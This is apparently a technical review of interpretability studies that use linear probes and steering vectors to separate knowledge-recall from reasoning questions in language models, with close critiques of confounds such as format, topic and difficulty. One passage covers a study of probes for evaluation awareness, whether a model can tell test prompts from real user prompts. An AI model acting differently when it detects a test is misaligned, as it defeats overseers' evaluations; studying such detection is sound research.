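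Many questions require both knowledge and reasoning. One exam question in their study gives the speed v of a sound wave of frequency f and asks how fast a wave of frequency 4f travels through the air. Someone who remembers that the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency can immediately answer v. Llama 3 8B instead started from the formula that speed is frequency times wavelength. It calculated that the wavelength falls to a quarter, but left the higher frequency out of the product and answered v/4. Legal questions also require both, since answering them takes knowing a rule of law and applying it to a particular case.

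Whether a question requires knowledge or reasoning also depends on the model. A model that saw a mathematics problem and its solution during training may simply recall the answer, and a model that has not learned a fact may infer it from others. The label therefore describes what a question appears to need, which may differ from what the model does. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) uses the term "factual recall" and avoids equating it with memorization. Hong and colleagues call it memorization, which they define as solving familiar problems but failing on altered versions. Knowing the capital of the United States is different from this, but their study groups the two together.

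Dividing questions into knowledge and reasoning is also coarse. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. The paper tests whether linear probes can predict a question's level from the residual streams of four open-weight models.

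### One direction for six datasets

Hong and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. For each, they used a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions.

Two of their six datasets, GSM8K and MGSM, consist of school mathematics problems and count as reasoning. GSM8K is in English, and MGSM has translations into ten other languages. PopQA, which has short factual questions about people, places and other entities, and the humanities part of C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, count as memory. The last two datasets are parts of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question and subjects ranging from physics to law. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each MMLU-Pro question from 0 for pure memory to 1 for pure reasoning, then put questions above 0.5 in the reasoning part and the rest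 in the memory part.

GPT-4o scored the questions under written instructions to add 0.5 if a question contained numbers or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for a unit conversion, and to subtract 0.4 if the answer appeared word for word in science textbooks. The bottom of the scale covered both factual recall and inference from knowledge of the humanities. One example in the instructions, a legal question about an injured neighbour, requires several steps of reasoning but gets only 0.35. The two parts of MMLU-Pro therefore differ in subject and in how often numbers appear, and the direction may partly reflect those differences.

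Three of the researchers also scored 100 questions by the same rules. Their average scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.851 with GPT-4o's, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed completely. This suggests that GPT-4o applied the rules much as a person would, but it doesn't show that the rules measure reasoning.

The researchers found the direction by taking the activation h at the last token of each question and computing the difference in means at every layer, r = m_R − m_K, where m_R and m_K are the averages for reasoning and memory questions. Each question's score is r·h. In all eight models, reasoning questions mostly had positive scores and memory questions mostly negative ones, especially in the middle layers. The same direction separated the two types across languages and for both multiple-choice and open questions. In every model family except OLMo 2, the base and instruction-tuned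 models had very similar scores from layer to layer, which suggests that the distinction already forms during pretraining. The paper shows the separation in plots but gives no held-out accuracy or AUROC, so it is hard to tell how many questions have scores with the wrong sign.

Hong and colleagues treat a score of zero as the boundary between the two types, but the method doesn't guarantee this. The point halfway between the two average scores is

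r · (m_R + m_K) / 2 = (‖m_R‖² − ‖m_K‖²) / 2

which is zero only if the two average activations have the same length. The signs in the middle layers suggest that zero is a reasonable boundary there, but it may be a poor one at other layers or in other models.

In MMLU-Pro, questions that GPT-4o gave higher scores also tended to score higher along the direction. The Spearman correlation was 0.840 for Llama 3 8B base and 0.752 for Mistral 7B base. The researchers conclude that questions lie on a spectrum from recall to reasoning, with mixed questions in the middle.

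These correlations are weaker evidence for a spectrum than they look. A direction that ranked every question in the upper half of GPT-4o's scores above every question in the lower half, but ordered the questions within each half at random, would still have a Spearman correlation of about 0.75 with those scores. The researchers also used GPT-4o's scores to choose the two groups from which they computed the direction. Real directions put some questions in the wrong half, so the 0.840 for Llama probably does reflect some correct ordering within the halves. Computing the correlation separately within each half, on new questions, would be a better test.

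Programming problems also suggest a spectrum. Problems from MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python tasks, fall near the boundary in both Llama and Mistral. Hong and colleagues attribute this to programming requiring both memory and reasoning. However, programming problems also look unlike the questions in either group, and text unrelated to either type might fall in the middle too. Plotting unrelated requests, such as those for recipes or poems, would help distinguish these explanations.

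### Steering along the direction

To test whether the direction affects the models' answers, the researchers steered the base models with it, at one layer and on every token of the question:

h′ = h + α·r

A positive α moves the activation towards the average reasoning question, and a negative α moves it towards the average memory question. The researchers used positive values for the reasoning datasets and negative values for the memory datasets. They chose the size of α by testing values in steps of 0.05 on validation questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

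| Dataset | Sign of α | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, memory part | − | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | − | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
| C-Eval, humanities | − | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | + | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
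| GSM8K | + | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MGSM | + | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and stayed the same in the other two, but the gains varied widely. On the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, Gemma gained 15.5 points and Mistral only 0.9. Nine of the 22 gains were smaller than two points, and the table has no margins of error.

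The average gain is nearly 8 points on each part of MMLU-Pro but between 1 and 3 points on each of the other datasets. The answer format may explain some of this difference. The researchers let the models generate only 200 tokens, so steering could raise accuracy on multiple-choice questions by making a model name an option sooner. OLMo's accuracy on the reasoning part before steering, 11.3%, is close to the 10% expected from guessing, which would be consistent with many unusable answers. Counting the unusable answers before and after steering would test this explanation.

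The researchers chose the sign of α from the known type of each dataset. This is a fair test of the theory, since the theory predicts which sign should help. But getting these gains in practice requires knowing the type of each question first, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when a system has to guess it.

A larger problem is that the paper reports no control with random directions. Such a control would add random vectors of the same length as r and tune α in the same way. Because tuning selects the best of several values, even a random direction might produce some gains.

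Another experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers tried positive and negative values of α on the memory part of MMLU-Pro, on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic. GSM-Symbolic contains 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with the numbers and other details changed. In all four models, increasing α from zero improved accuracy on both sets of mathematics problems, while decreasing it improved accuracy on the memory questions. A random direction would be unlikely to produce this pattern in four models, but a direction that simply represented mathematics could.

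Negative values of α reduced accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and at α = −0.05, accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K problems during training and were answering some of them from memory. If so, GSM8K problems are worded as reasoning questions but are partly knowledge questions for these models. The evidence is indirect because the altered problems in GSM-Symbolic might be harder for other reasons.

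The researchers also steered individual MMLU-Pro questions that lay on the wrong side of the boundary according to their GPT-4o scores. They took the 184 that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly and pushed each one towards the side that matched its score. Accuracy rose from 0 to 0.21, or about 39 questions. These included the sound-wave question, which the model now answered with v.

The model had answered all 184 questions incorrectly before steering, so accuracy could only rise. Picking at random from the nine options it hadn't chosen would have got about 11% right. Steering did better than that, but the right answer is often a model's second choice, so any disturbance might also do better than random guessing. The experiment also left out misplaced questions that the model had answered correctly, so it doesn't show how many right answers the same steering would have changed to wrong ones.

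### Separate components for recall and reasoning

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for layers, attention heads and neurons that specialise in either recall or reasoning. Their dataset has only 60 prompts, half for recall and half for reasoning. One recall prompt asks for the capital of France. The reasoning prompts include puzzles in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad. One puzzle gives sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, with English translations, and asks the model to translate new English sentences into Chickasaw. The model is unlikely to have learned much Chickasaw, so it has to infer the grammar from the examples.

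Some of the reasoning prompts are much easier. One states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The model could recall the answer or copy it from the prompt, so the question doesn't clearly require reasoning. The prompt is also nearly three times as long as the question about the capital, although the paper describes the two groups as equal in length.

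The researchers compared the two groups of prompts without training probes, using simpler measures such as the size of the activations and how widely each attention head spreads its attention. They found consistent differences in 583 attention heads (74%), of which 239 favoured recall, 219 favoured reasoning and 125 were mixed. About a third of the MLP neurons also favoured one type. These widespread differences are hard to interpret because one group contains short factual questions and the other long translation puzzles.

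The researchers then disabled the components that they had identified and measured the change in performance:

| Components disabled | Change on recall | Change on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, equal in number | −2% | −2% |

Because each intervention mainly affected one type of question, general damage to the model can't easily explain the result. This study also includes the random control that the steering experiments lack. But with 30 prompts of each type, each prompt accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so a 15% drop is only four or five answers. The 2% drops are smaller than a single answer, so the figures must be averages over several runs or use a finer measure than right and wrong answers. The paper describes only one set of prompts. If the researchers used it both to choose the components and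 to test them, the effects would probably be smaller on new prompts.

According to the description of the experiments, the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for all of their analysis, so the results are evidence about one model. The abstract claims a consistent pattern across the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, but the conclusion lists Llama and Mistral among the models the researchers plan to study next.

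The paper also says that early and middle layers mainly support recall while deeper layers support reasoning, but its cross-validation only partly confirms this. The researchers repeated the analysis on five subsets of the data and kept the layers that had the same specialisation in at least four. Of the model's 28 layers, 15 consistently favoured recall, and most of those were early or middle layers. Only layers 1, 2 and 18 consistently favoured reasoning, and the first two are near the input. Layers 17, 19 and 25 favoured recall, even though they are in the range the paper associates with reasoning. The ablations may show that some components matter more for one type of question, but they don't support a simple division by depth.

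Studies that use "memorization" in a different sense, as the opposite of generalization, also disagree about how separate the mechanisms are. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues (2025) link particular neurons to each behaviour and conclude that models have a modular structure. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how models memorize incorrect labels in their training data, and found that this memorization builds on the model's reasoning mechanisms rather than overriding them. Neither result translates directly to factual questions, but the second is a reason to doubt that models switch between a memory mode and a reasoning mode.

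### Does the direction stay the same after further training?

A direction found in one version of a model may not work in the next. Nabi tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers, using 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500 and 200 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. In an earlier comparison of MATH-500 with PopQA, question length alone had separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.994, so Nabi matched the length distributions in the final set, which reduced the AUROC to 0.66.

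The difference in means still separated the two groups perfectly on held-out questions, with an AUROC of 1.00 at the best layer. A logistic regression probe that used all 1,024 entries of the activation did no better. A classifier that used only which words appear in each question reached 0.991, so vocabulary alone distinguishes these datasets almost as well as the activations do.

Nabi then compared the model with a publicly available version that someone else had trained further on GSM8K. That training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times and learns to favour attempts that score above the group's average. Nabi recomputed the difference in means for this version, and the new direction separated the questions just as well as the old one. However, the cosine between the two directions averaged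 only 0.453 across the layers, an angle of about 63 degrees. At one layer in the middle of the model, it fell to 0.173, or about 80 degrees.

The two directions still have much in common. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is usually within 0.06 of zero. Different directions can also separate the same questions equally well. In the original model, the difference in means and the logistic regression direction each reached an AUROC of 1.00, although their average cosine was 0.85. Nabi reports scores only for newly fitted directions, so it is unknown whether the old direction can still separate the questions in the new model. Nabi also doesn't compare this change with changes in unrelated directions, so the whole space may have rotated along with this one.

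Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did test the old direction and got very different results. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems with a modified form of GRPO. Before training, they computed a direction from a mixture of datasets much like the one in the 2025 study, plus mathematics problems that GPT-4o had divided into those that need only a standard formula and those that need several deductions. They recomputed the direction during training, and by the end it had turned by only 5.75 degrees in the smaller model and 4.86 degrees in the larger one. The original direction still classified questions about as well as before, with accuracy going from 0.926 to 0.924 in the smaller model and staying above 0.84 in the larger one. Nabi incorrectly cites this work as assuming a stable direction without testing it directly.

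Several differences could explain the conflict. Xia and colleagues used larger models, a very low learning rate and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measured the direction only at the final layer, and their training method used that direction to adjust the rewards. Nabi's model came from an outside source, so Nabi could not relate the change to particular training settings. Neither study varies these factors one at a time. For now, recomputing the direction after each round of training seems safest, and it takes little computing power.

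The adjusted rewards also test whether the direction is useful. Xia and colleagues rewarded novel responses on the reasoning side of the direction and penalised responses on the memory side that differed from them. With these rewards, the larger model got 18.3% right on a single attempt at AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems, compared with 10.4% with ordinary GRPO and 15.6% with the best method that rewarded novelty without the direction. The researchers removed four parts of their method one at a time and found that each helped, but they did not try replacing the direction with a random one.

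Their classification of the responses also shows that zero is hard to use as the boundary. AIME problems are reasoning items by almost any definition, yet after training only 40% of the smaller model's responses and 60% of the larger model's had a positive score. The models may have relied heavily on memorized methods. But zero may also no longer separate the two types, because the researchers computed the direction from the last token of each question and then applied it to the average activation over a whole response.

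## Does the separation reflect reasoning, or format, topic and difficulty?

The knowledge and reasoning questions in these experiments also differ in wording, topic and difficulty, and a probe can use any of those differences to tell them apart. In Nabi's experiment, for example, vocabulary alone separated the two types almost as well as the activations did, so little of the separation needs to be explained by reasoning.

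Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that format explains the whole separation. Their main control can't support a claim that strong, but their criticism of the usual design is sound.

### Three benchmarks, three types of reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues compared three types of reasoning with each other, rather than comparing reasoning with knowledge. Deduction works out what must follow from given statements, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. They gave Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, 250 questions of each type, with each type taken from a different benchmark.

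| Benchmark | Assigned type | Content | Options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | Logic problems about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | School science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| αNLI | Abductive | Two observations and possible explanations | 2 | 91.2% |

All the prompts followed one template and ended in the same words, so the last token was always the same. They still differed in layout, because the science questions had no separate passage and the αNLI questions had only two options. At each layer, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on the last token's activation to predict the type of reasoning. The probes' cross-validated accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32.

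A second probe, trained to predict the benchmark, also reached 100%. This was inevitable because the deductive questions were exactly the LogiQA questions, so the two probes had the same labels. When the researchers left out αNLI, the probe still separated the other two benchmarks almost perfectly. Both have four answer options, so the number of options can't explain that result.

The labels are doubtful, especially for ARC, where many questions may need only a remembered science fact. Sahoo and colleagues make a good argument that this strengthens their case. If the probe detected induction, its output should differ from the label on some of the ARC questions that don't require induction. It never did, so the probe was probably detecting which benchmark each question came from.

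The reported 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that predicts question type from the number of options alone looks wrong. Two options always mean αNLI, so the classifier should get all 250 of those questions right. The other 500 questions have four options, and the classifier can label them all as either remaining type and be right half the time. Its accuracy should therefore be 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. A classifier gets 33.3% if it gives every question the same label, so there may be an error in the classifier or in the recorded option counts.

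### Removing the benchmark also removes the label

The main evidence for the conclusion about format comes from a regression. For each question, the researchers listed what they called format features: which benchmark it came from, how many options it had and how long the model's response was. They used ridge regression to predict the activation h from these features f and kept only the part that the regression couldn't predict, called the residual:

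r = h − ĥ(f)

New probes trained on the residuals were correct about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Sahoo and colleagues concluded that no reasoning-specific difference remained after they removed format.

However, the features include the benchmark, which is the same as the type label. The residual probes would have fallen to about chance whatever the model represented. To see why, first consider a regression without a penalty. The benchmark enters as three indicators, each equal to 1 for one benchmark and 0 for the others. Least squares chooses the coefficient of each indicator so that the errors for that benchmark add up to zero:

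Σ rᵢ = 0 over all questions from one benchmark

The average residual is therefore zero for LogiQA, ARC and αNLI. If the regression uses a ridge penalty λ, the averages differ slightly from zero. With 250 questions of each type, a regression on the indicators alone leaves λ/(250 + λ) of each type's original distance from the overall average, or 0.4% if λ is 1.

The next step is to find the best probe for residuals whose class means are all zero. With three types, logistic regression gives each question i a probability pᵢₖ for each type k, and training minimises the cross-entropy L. The slope of L with respect to the weights for type k is

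∂L/∂wₖ = (1/N) · [Σᵢ pᵢₖ rᵢ − Σ rᵢ over questions of type k]

If all the weights and constants are zero, every pᵢₖ is 1/3. The first sum is a third of the sum of all residuals, which is zero, and the second sum is also zero, so the loss is flat there. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the weights, so a flat point is its minimum. The L2 penalty is also smallest at zero, so the best probe ignores the residuals, gives each type a probability of 1/3 and is right a third of the time. In cross-validation, the averages over the training questions aren't exactly zero, so the fitted weights aren't either, but they mostly reflect noise.

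A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) extends this to every loss that is convex in the probe's output. The proof uses Jensen's inequality to show that a linear probe's average loss is at least as large as it would be if every activation were replaced by the average for its class. If all classes have the same average, the replaced activations are identical, so the probe can't use them to tell the classes apart. LEACE is designed to erase a concept from activations by making the class averages equal. Sahoo and colleagues' control does nearly the same to the types of reasoning they wanted to study.

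Imagine that one entry of the activation were an excellent detector of reasoning type, with these values for two questions of each type:

| Type | Original values | Average | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | 4 and 6 | 5 | −1 and 1 |
| Inductive | 1 and 3 | 2 | −1 and 1 |
| Abductive | −2 and 0 | −1 | −1 and 1 |

The original values separate the question types perfectly, but the residuals are identical. A model that represented only the prompt's layout would give the same result, so the control can't distinguish between the two models.

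Residuals can contain information about the question type even when a linear probe's accuracy on them is at chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, points out that when the class means are equal, non-linear probes may still recover a label and some linear scores can rank the classes better than chance. Suppose one entry of the residual is 1 for nine of ten deductive questions and −9 for the tenth, and −1 for nine of ten inductive questions and 9 for the tenth. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression gives this entry no weight. But the entry's sign classifies 18 of the 20 questions correctly, and using its value as a score gives an AUROC of 0.81.

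Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that including the benchmark may remove real signal along with format. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but leave this to future work. That would be a fairer test, but both features still overlap with the label. Having two options identifies every αNLI question, so removing the option count gives the abductive questions the same average as the other two types combined. Response length is a property of the answer rather than the prompt. If deductive problems need longer answers because they take more steps, removing length also removes part of the difference in reasoning.

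### Evidence from the model's answers and from steering

The researchers also tested whether the model reasons differently on the three benchmarks. They wrote a description of each type of reasoning and used the model's last-layer activations to find which description each written answer most resembled. The closest description matched the intended type for 42.5% of the answers, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. They took this as a sign that the model uses largely the same strategy on all three benchmarks.

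The result points the other way under the paper's own criterion, which was that agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy to the task. With 750 answers, the standard error under chance is about 1.7 percentage points, so 42.5% is more than five standard errors above chance. But this isn't good evidence of adaptation, because vocabulary could produce the same result. The description of deduction mentions syllogisms and formal proof, and answers to logic problems may resemble it because they use similar words.

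In the steering experiment, the researchers took questions that the model had answered incorrectly and added the difference between two types' average activations at layer 32. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, while random directions of the same length corrected 31.7% on average. Out of 20 random directions, five did at least as well as the real one, which gives

p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

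The experiment used at most 15 questions. If it used all 15, the two percentages correspond to 6 and 4.75 corrected answers. With 20 random directions, p can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, so the real direction had to correct more answers than every random one to reach the usual 5% threshold. A test this small could easily miss a real effect.

The random directions still help in judging Hong and colleagues' experiment, in which steering corrected 21% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers but had no random control. Here, random directions corrected nearly a third. The comparison is loose, because these questions had two or four options and Hong and colleagues' had ten. But the result confirms that disturbing a model can correct many wrong answers, even when the direction is random.

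Sahoo and colleagues' objection to the design doesn't depend on any of these controls. If every question of one type comes from one dataset, even high accuracy can't show whether a probe detects the type or the dataset. The same applies to comparisons of GSM8K with PopQA. The study doesn't show that format explains the entire separation, or that the model has no distinct representation of each type. The benchmarks also differ in topic and difficulty, so the alternative explanation is broader than format.

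### Varying format and label separately

To find out which of two properties a probe uses, researchers need questions in which the two don't always occur together. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built such a set for a different label, whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. In most studies, test prompts look like benchmark questions and user prompts look like casual requests. Devbunova added the two missing combinations by having a language model rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and by using the opening lines of dialogues from a comprehension benchmark as casual test prompts.

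One probe was trained only on the two usual groups, which had matching length distributions, and another was trained on all four groups. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test, using activations from layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompts | Probe trained on two groups | Probe trained on four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
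| User requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had clearly learned to recognise the format of the prompts. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on it. The probe would have looked nearly perfect if Devbunova had tested it only on held-out prompts from the two usual groups.

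The second probe may have learned to recognise four sources, which is a simpler explanation than Devbunova's conclusion that it learned the underlying concept. The four groups come from different sources, and a linear probe can give four clusters any combination of labels as long as their centres don't all lie in one plane. The probe's results on new sources support the simpler explanation, because it classified none of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both are benchmarks for testing model safety. Researchers need to vary the format separately and also take the test questions from sources that the probe hasn't seen.

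### Splitting a single benchmark

Hong and colleagues took both reasoning and memory questions from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, where every question is multiple-choice, and the two types still separated. Differences between benchmarks therefore can't fully explain their result. But the two groups of questions can differ in subject, use of numerals, length and difficulty.

A probe can score well at separating reasoning items from knowledge items by detecting only their subject. Suppose a test has 100 physics questions, 80 of them reasoning items, and 100 law questions, 10 of them reasoning items. A probe that only distinguishes physics from law would label every physics question a reasoning item and every law question a knowledge item. It would be right on 80 + 90 = 170 of the 200 questions, or 85%. Its AUROC would be about 0.85 over the whole test but exactly 0.5 within each subject, so reporting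 the score separately for each subject would reveal the problem.

Numerals are harder to deal with because Hong and colleagues' scoring rules counted them towards reasoning, so they are part of the label. A regression that removed the effect of numerals would also remove much of the label, as removing the benchmark did for Sahoo and colleagues. The useful test questions are those that break the link between numerals and reasoning, such as logic puzzles without numbers and history questions that ask for a date. A direction that represents reasoning should put the puzzles on the reasoning side and the history questions on the knowledge side.

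Researchers can check for the influence of length and vocabulary by measuring how well the text alone predicts the label. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, sets a strict standard for the related task of detecting whether a model saw a benchmark during training. Someone who sees only the text of the questions should do no better than chance at telling the two sets apart. Question types can't fully meet this standard, because a reader can usually see whether a question requires a calculation. A more realistic standard is that simple features, such as word counts, length and numerals, shouldn't predict the type of new questions.

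Braun also found that the accuracy of baseline probes on Pythia models varied by up to 29.1 percentage points across layers. Across six pairs of question sets, this variation was larger when the two sets differed more in their surface text (correlation 0.87). So a rise in accuracy towards the later layers, as in Sahoo and colleagues' study, isn't evidence that the probe detects reasoning.

### Difficulty as an alternative explanation

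Reasoning questions are often harder than knowledge questions, and probes can predict difficulty from activations before the model starts to answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics competitions, each with a difficulty rating based on students' results. Linear probes predicted these ratings with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 in Qwen2.5-Math and GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for word frequencies alone and 0.15 for length. The probes were worse at predicting how often the model itself would solve each problem, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) also found that human difficulty was easier to predict than model difficulty, across 60 models.

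A difficulty probe can also separate datasets. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a probe on DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with difficulty ratings. The probe rated the school problems in GSM8K as easier. Both datasets consist of reasoning problems, so a difference in type can't explain the gap. Hong and colleagues' two parts of MMLU-Pro also differ in difficulty, since all four models did worse on the reasoning part before steering.

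Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, tested whether training a model to reason at length makes difficulty easier to read. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. To measure difficulty, they collected results from 32 models and fitted a Rasch model, in which the chance that model j solves problem i is

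P(j solves i) = σ(θⱼ − bᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the problem's difficulty. They then trained ridge regression probes to predict bᵢ from the last token of the prompt. They compared six models trained for extended reasoning with ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts.

On programming problems, probes explained about the same share of the variation in difficulty (R²) in ordinary models as in reasoning models, and which type had the higher R² varied between pairs of models. Difficulty is therefore a possible confound for both. A baseline probe that used five simple features of the prompt, including its length and how many numbers it contained, had an R² of only 0.04 for programming and 0.08 for mathematics. This baseline is weak because it doesn't include which words appear, and Lugoloobi and colleagues found that word frequencies predict difficulty quite well.

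Gjølbye and colleagues also report a case where removing a confound by regression makes sense. They tracked the activation as the model wrote its answer and measured the directness of its path, which is the straight-line distance between the start and end divided by the path's length. Longer answers almost automatically have less direct paths, and harder problems get longer answers. For reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 before they removed the effect of answer length and +0.41 after. Regression can work here because difficulty still varies somewhat among answers of similar length, whereas in Sahoo and colleagues' benchmark, length determines the property of interest.

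The result of correcting for length depends on how the researchers model its effect. Two versions of the correction ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96), but the main version had a correlation of −0.003 with a third and −0.62 with a fourth. Choosing questions that already match on the confound avoids having to guess the right formula.

Gjølbye and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty direction produces the pattern in the paths. For programming problems, they removed linearly readable difficulty from one reasoning model's activations. This reduced the probe's R² from 0.215 to 0.012 but left the correlation with directness unchanged at 0.483. That is weak evidence, because removing any three directions out of 3,584 hardly changes distances. Their steering experiment is more informative, and it found that pushing the model along the difficulty direction had no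 clearer effect on the paths or the length of its reasoning than pushing it in a random direction.

### A matched experiment

A better test would use knowledge and reasoning questions with the same format, topic and difficulty, then score the probe on unfamiliar wording. Existing datasets rarely contain such questions. When Nabi tried to pair MATH-500 problems with PopQA questions of nearly the same length, only 20 examples were left. Even simple accuracy comparisons between types of reasoning are rare. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning, notes a lack of studies that test the same models on different types under consistent conditions.

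Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, show how to match vocabulary between deductive and abductive problems. They built 216 of each from the same 27 sets of terms, all with three options. In one problem, everything that was in a bag is white, and some balls are white. The best explanation is that the balls were in the bag, but nothing follows deductively about where they came from. Both types share the same topics and terms, although their task instructions differ.

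The question types also differ in difficulty. Without worked examples, GPT-4 got 72.2% of the deductive problems right but only 41.7% of the abductive ones, and Llama 3 8B got 43.5% and 37.5%. Researchers therefore have to balance difficulty even when the wording matches.

Fartale and colleagues wrote both of their question types from the same facts, but the wording and length still differed. Another approach is to ask different questions about one story. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes a version of GSM8K that keeps each story but replaces the mathematical question with one whose answer appears in the text. For a story about someone selling clips to her friends, the new question is what she sold. The same method can produce knowledge questions. Take this story:

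Ana, Ben and Carla are in the capital of Peru, and each has a hexagonal tile. Ana is 12 years old. Ben is 3 years younger than Ana, and Carla is 2 years younger than Ben.

| | Answer is a name | Answer is a number |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Which city are they in? (Lima) | How many sides has each tile? (6) |
| Reasoning | Which child is the youngest? (Carla) | How many years old is Carla? (7) |

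The four prompts have the same facts, the same format and almost the same length. Each type has one question that starts with "Which" and one that starts with "How many", so neither the opening words nor the kind of answer reveals the type. A fifth question, "How many years old is Ana?", requires only copying from the story and differs from one of the reasoning questions by a single name. If other versions of the story change which child's age is given, the name won't reveal the type either.

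To balance difficulty, researchers could ask each model every question several times and keep equal numbers of knowledge and reasoning questions at each success rate. They should also balance how many people get each question right, since Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted difficulty for humans more accurately than difficulty for the model. Balancing can create a confound if the hard knowledge questions all concern obscure facts and the reasoning questions don't. Stories that vary both the obscurity of the facts and the number of steps would reduce this risk.

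Researchers should train the probe on some story templates and test it on others with different topics and vocabulary. For instance, they could train it on stories about ages and capital cities, then test it on stories about distances and chemical elements. Twenty versions of one story are closer to one observation than to twenty, so the margin of error should depend on the number of unseen templates. Researchers should also train and test a classifier given only the text, using the same split.

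If the text classifier falls to chance on the new templates while the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.9, format, topic and difficulty are unlikely to explain the separation. The activations would then contain something that reasoning questions share across subjects. This could be the number of steps rather than reasoning in general, so the test should include problems with one, two and three steps. If the probe also falls to chance, the earlier separations probably reflect differences between datasets, although a non-linear probe or another token position might still find a difference between question types. Researchers should also score the matched questions with a direction computed from GSM8K and PopQA, without refitting it, to see how much of the original separation remains.

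## Can activations predict whether an answer is right?

Linear probes can predict whether a model's answer is right, with AUROC values mostly between 0.7 and 0.9 in recent studies. Some of this success may come from detecting hard questions, as with the classifier that Kadavath and colleagues trained. Signals that take less compute, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens, also predict correctness and match probes in some comparisons.

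### Before, after and across the answer

A correctness probe can detect different things depending on whether it reads activations from the end of the prompt, the end of the answer or the whole response.

If a model samples ten different answers to the same prompt, the activation at the prompt's last token is identical each time, so a probe on that activation gives all ten answers the same score. A probe at this position is useful for deciding, before the model answers, whether to send the question to a stronger model.

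*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tests a linear probe on 444 programming tasks. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass with an average AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Length is a weak baseline, though. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' work on mathematics problems, word frequencies predicted difficulty far better than length did, so a classifier based on the task's text would have been a stronger baseline.

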